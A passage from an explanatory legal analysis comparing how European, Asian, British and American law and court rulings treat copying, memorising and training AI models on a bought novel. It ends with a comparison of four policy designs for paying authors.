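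Even among the recent bestsellers that Brown and colleagues examined, most had no notice, so a company that skipped the books with notices would still have most of the list.

#### Could the company keep the file?

Article 4(2) allows a company to keep its copies "for as long as is necessary for the purposes of text and data mining". A European court would have trouble applying article 4 to Anthropic's plan to store everything forever, especially the scanned books it had not selected for training.

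The company could argue that it always needs the file because it is always preparing another model. That would be a fair argument for a book it trains on regularly, but if courts accepted it for every book, the time limit would have very little effect.

Alsup approved the digital library copies whether or not Anthropic used them for training, but under article 4 the company would have to link each file to text and data mining. Destroying the paper books would not help its case, since the exception does not depend on a digital copy replacing the print one. European law is clearer than American law about training on a bought book, and considerably stricter about keeping a digital copy.

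### When the model retains the text

The Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that the European exception does not cover everything that can happen in training. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT produced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests.

The court accepted that the mining exception could cover copies made to assemble a training dataset, because those copies serve analysis. But it found that OpenAI's models had also memorised the lyrics, which it treated as a further copy inside the model. It held that the exception did not cover this copy, because keeping a retrievable copy of a song is not analysing it. The court also held OpenAI, not the person typing the request, responsible for the lyrics in the answers.

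Alsup, by contrast, found training fair even assuming the models had memorised the books. Under the Munich court's approach, a company could buy the $8 novel, find no notice in it, and lawfully scan it and train on it. The company would still infringe if the finished model could recite the novel, even though it had bought a copy. An ordinary novel is less likely to cause this problem than a famous song, because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data.

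The same court went further in July 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, reports that the court found four kinds of infringement in six sample compositions, including copying for training in the United States and memorisation in the model in Germany. The judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which is still a copy even though compression has removed some detail. Suno must pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026).

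The Munich judges applied American law to the copying in the United States and, after 30 pages on fair use, found infringement. They held that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had taken them from YouTube by getting round its download restrictions, so the ruling conflicts less directly with Alsup's than it first appears. A company that had bought the book it copied would have a better case. An American novelist also could not assume that a German court would hear her claim, because the Munich court's jurisdiction over the American copying rested on a German law about collecting societies such as GEMA.

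A week before the first Munich ruling, the English High Court took a different view in Getty Images' case against Stability AI over an image generator. It held that a model that does not store the pictures is not an infringing copy of them. The Freelance reads the *Suno* decision as directly contradicting this. The disagreement is partly about evidence, since GEMA could show that the model reproduced lyrics nearly word for word. But the courts also differ on whether numbers count as a copy of a work if the work can be recovered from them, and only a higher court can settle that.

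### Like Company v. Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's top court, comes from Hungary. The news website operator Like Company complains that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them in its answers. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026) recounts Google's reply that the answers did not reproduce the articles, and that the mining exception or an older exception for temporary copies would cover any reproduction.

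On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended that the court decline to answer the questions about training. His reasons, given in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), were that there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the press publishers' right covers.

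He then answered the questions anyway. In his view, training involves reproduction, but the mining exception generally permits it. He also concluded that the exception need not be read more narrowly to satisfy the three-step test, an international standard that limits copyright exceptions to special cases which do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice its owner. Korea's fair use provision contains a very similar condition, so Korean AI companies will probably cite him.

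This helps a company that buys the $8 novel, but less than a judgment would, because an advocate general's opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had urged the judges to be cautious because the facts were unclear and the consequences could be far-reaching. If the court follows Szpunar's advice, it will not rule on training, and European companies will have to wait for another case.

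His recommendations on chatbot answers are stricter. He thinks an answer can infringe if it repeats an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall. Lawful access therefore matters for answers as well as for training.

#### Books scanned in America

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* argues that this duty applies wherever a model was trained, even if the training was lawful there. On that reading, the duty could cover Anthropic even though it scanned its books in the United States.

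On that reading, Anthropic would have to respect a notice in a novel it scanned in America if it offered the resulting model in Europe. This fits the Act's stated aim of stopping companies from gaining an advantage by training under laxer rules, though IPKat acknowledges that others see the reading as an attempt to apply EU law abroad. The novel's author would depend largely on regulators, because a company's duty to have a policy does not itself give the author a right to damages for copying in Nevada.

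### Japan asks about purpose and Singapore about access

Japan's exception, article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, has been in force since 2019. It allows people to use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, if their purpose is not to enjoy, or let others enjoy, the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. The article lists data analysis among its examples. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

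Article 30-4 applies to commercial companies, and its text doesn't require lawful access to a work or let rightsholders opt out. A company could buy or borrow the $8 novel, scan it and train on it. In guidance from 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs took the view that an author's objection alone does not remove a work from the exception. It also warned companies against knowingly collecting material from pirate sites.

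The exception has limits that matter for novels. According to the agency, it does not cover training a model specifically to reproduce an author's expression, because enjoyment is one of the purposes. It presumably would not cover a library that engineers could read for pleasure, either. Copying can also fall outside the exception if it causes unreasonable harm by damaging a market meant for AI developers. The agency's example is a database sold for data analysis.

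That example raises a difficult question about books. Suppose a publisher sells a clean dataset of its novels for training, and a company instead buys the paperbacks and scans them. The company has not copied the dataset, but it has avoided paying for it. An author could call this unreasonable harm, and she would have a better argument than an author whose publisher sells no such dataset. But if selling a dataset were enough to defeat the exception, article 30-4 would work much like an opt-out, which the legislature did not include.

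Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 is more precise. It permits copying for "computational data analysis", which the Act defines to include using a work as an example to improve a computer program. A company must have lawful access to the copy it works from, and it normally loses the exception if it knows that copy is infringing. It may not use the copies it makes for any other purpose, and it may share them only to verify results or for joint research.

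Buying the book gives the company more legal protection in Singapore than anywhere else. Once the company has bought the $8 novel, the author cannot opt out, and section 187 voids any contract term that excludes the exception. A signed promise not to scan the book would therefore be unenforceable in Singapore to the extent that it prevented analysis, whereas an American publisher could at least try to enforce one.

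Section 244 sets no date for deleting the file, but its rule against other uses would restrict a general library. The copies that Anthropic's staff made for purposes other than training would need a different defence in Singapore. The author's main complaint about section 244 is that she receives at most a royalty on one copy and can do nothing to change that.

### India would charge a royalty

India's commerce ministry published a working paper in December 2025 that proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and copyright owners could not refuse but would have a right to payment. Developers would pay a share of the revenue from their models to a single non-profit body, which would distribute the money. A government committee would set the rate.

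Buying the $8 novel would settle the question of access, but the developer would still owe a royalty. The amount would depend on the rate and on how many works share the money. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year from its models in India, the rate is 1 per cent, and half of the $5 million goes to 500,000 books. Each book would earn $5 a year. With ten such developers, each book would earn $50 a year. The author would get far less than from a licence like HarperCollins's, but the payments would continue for as long as the models made money.

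The proposal has stalled. The committee promised a second paper within two months of the first, but that paper was still not ready in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

The Delhi High Court has given developers some encouragement. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on its reports. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the ruling as the first Indian decision to consider whether training infringes copyright, and calls the result a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Justice Amit Bansal thought an injunction would hurt Indian AI development and ChatGPT's millions of users. He also held that building language models would become unviable if it required licences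 from many sources.

Thyagarajan presents this as a disagreement with the ministry's paper. But Bansal's point about many sources is an objection to individual licences, which the ministry's single payment was designed to avoid. A developer could still object to the size of the royalty.

### Britain has dropped its preferred answer

Britain's only copyright exception for data analysis, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, covers non-commercial research by someone with lawful access to the work. Britain has no general fair use defence. A company that scanned the $8 novel in London to build a commercial model would therefore need a licence, even though it owned the book.

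In December 2024 the UK government proposed a European-style copyright exception for AI training, with an opt-out for rights holders. Writers, musicians and publishers objected strongly. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then required the government to report on copyright and AI and assess the economic effects of its options. In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and wanted more evidence before changing the law.

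The British position protects authors well in principle, but Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that Stability AI had trained its model in Britain. A strict national rule does little for an author if the company can ship the books to another country and scan them there. There is the same concern about new Korean legislation.

### American bills on disclosure and consent

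The TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on her work subpoena the relevant records. If the developer refused to comply, courts would presume it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. The owner could ask only about works she owns or controls, according to PPC Land's *Congress introduces subpoena rights for AI trained content*. The act would not decide whether training is lawful.

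This would help an author who suspects that a company has trained on her novel, since she would have no record of a purchase from a second-hand dealer. But the bill covers only material used for training, so an author whose book a company had scanned but not trained on might learn nothing about the file in its library. Ropers Majeski's *Prompting Protection* notes that the House version went to committee but had received no hearing or vote.

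A similar bill, the CLEAR Act, would put the burden on developers, so an author would not first need to suspect that their work had been used. IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works* (2026) explains that developers would have to give notice of the copyrighted works they used 30 days before releasing a model commercially, and that copyright owners could sue developers who did not.

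Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal propose a much larger change. Their AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue a company that uses their data or copyrighted work without express prior consent, including for AI training. Because this would be a new claim separate from copyright infringement, a finding of fair use would not automatically defeat it. Under the bill, a company that owned the $8 novel would need consent to train on it, just as one that had downloaded it would.

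None of these bills has become law, and supporters would have to reintroduce them after the current Congress ends in early January 2027. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the White House opposes any legislation that would affect how courts decide whether training is fair use. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House takes the view that training does not violate copyright, but it invites Congress to consider letting copyright owners bargain collectively without breaking competition law. In September, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI.

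### Four designs compared

These laws and proposals represent four ways to deal with training on a bought book.

| Design | Who gets paid? | Who bears the cost of clearing rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it to judges | Owners who win, settle or sell a licence | Nobody in advance; both sides pay for lawsuits |
| Exception with an opt-out | Owners who opt out and then sell a licence | Owners, who must object, and companies, which must check |
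| Compulsory licence | Every owner the collecting body can identify | The collecting body, out of the royalties |
| Prior consent | Owners who agree to a price | The company |

#### Leaving it to judges

American courts have been slow. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and the first appeal decision came six years later. Each ruling also covers only the parties and the evidence in front of the judge, so an author cannot tell from another author's loss whether she would win.

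Defenders of this approach would say its flexibility is useful while nobody knows how much AI output reduces book sales, because Congress would have to guess if it wrote a statute today. That is a good reason for Congress to wait a little, but waiting neither helps authors who cannot afford a lawsuit nor requires anyone to collect the missing evidence. Disclosure rules such as those in the TRAIN Act would improve this approach while leaving the decision to judges.

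#### An exception with an opt-out

Opting out puts the work on authors, many of whom will not know they need to object. It also works badly for books already in print, such as the $8 novel, which has no notice. Biga (2026) defends the European model in *The Battle for Data*, a study that Meta funded. He argues that the model spares developers from licensing every item while leaving owners in control, and that copyright still protects owners against infringing output. He accepts that it needs clear criteria and standard machine-readable reservations.

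Standard reservations would make it easier to opt out, but they would not ensure that anyone pays for permission afterwards. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition scholar Schrepel (2026) criticises Szpunar's opinion for assuming that publishers can bargain, which he says no competition authority has found. A company that can buy a million other novels has little need to negotiate over one. Opting out lets most authors keep their books out of training, which some of them want, but it is much less likely to earn them money.

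Even when an AI company buys a licence, the author may not receive the fee. Licences under article 4 pay the rightsholder, who is often a publisher, according to a paper described by Rijo (2026) in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. The paper also discusses levies on AI companies as another way to pay creators.

#### A compulsory licence

Authors object most to losing the power to refuse. A novelist who thinks AI will replace her would have to let companies train it on her books for whatever payment a committee considered fair. The usual reply is that she already has little power to refuse once a book is on the second-hand market. Under Alsup's ruling or section 244, a company can train on that book and owe her nothing, so $5 a year is an improvement.

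The reply is persuasive in Singapore, and in the United States as long as Alsup's ruling stands. It fails in Britain, where a commercial developer already needs her consent. The scheme's success would also depend on whether the collecting body could find authors and divide the money sensibly. A flat payment per book would be cheap to run but would pay the same for a pamphlet as for a long novel. Weighting payments by length or use would be fairer but would need records from developers, which a disclosure law could require.

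Of the four designs, this one makes the author's earnings depend least on the purchase. She would receive the same royalty whether the company bought her book new, bought it used or borrowed it.

#### Prior consent

Requiring consent gives authors the most control and makes developers pay to find them. When Senate Republicans proposed copyright limits on training in March 2026, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley warned that the proposal might exempt existing models, "locking in an oligopoly that would control all future AI", according to S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability* (2026). New developers would have to rely on a small and unrepresentative set of out-of-copyright works.

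Congress could reduce this problem by applying the rule to existing models too, or by requiring their owners to pay for past training. The Anthropic settlement suggests that developers could find the owners of most registered books. But for an out-of-print novel whose author has died and whose publisher has closed, there may be nobody who can consent. A consent rule would need an exception for such books, perhaps with a fee held in trust in case an heir appears.
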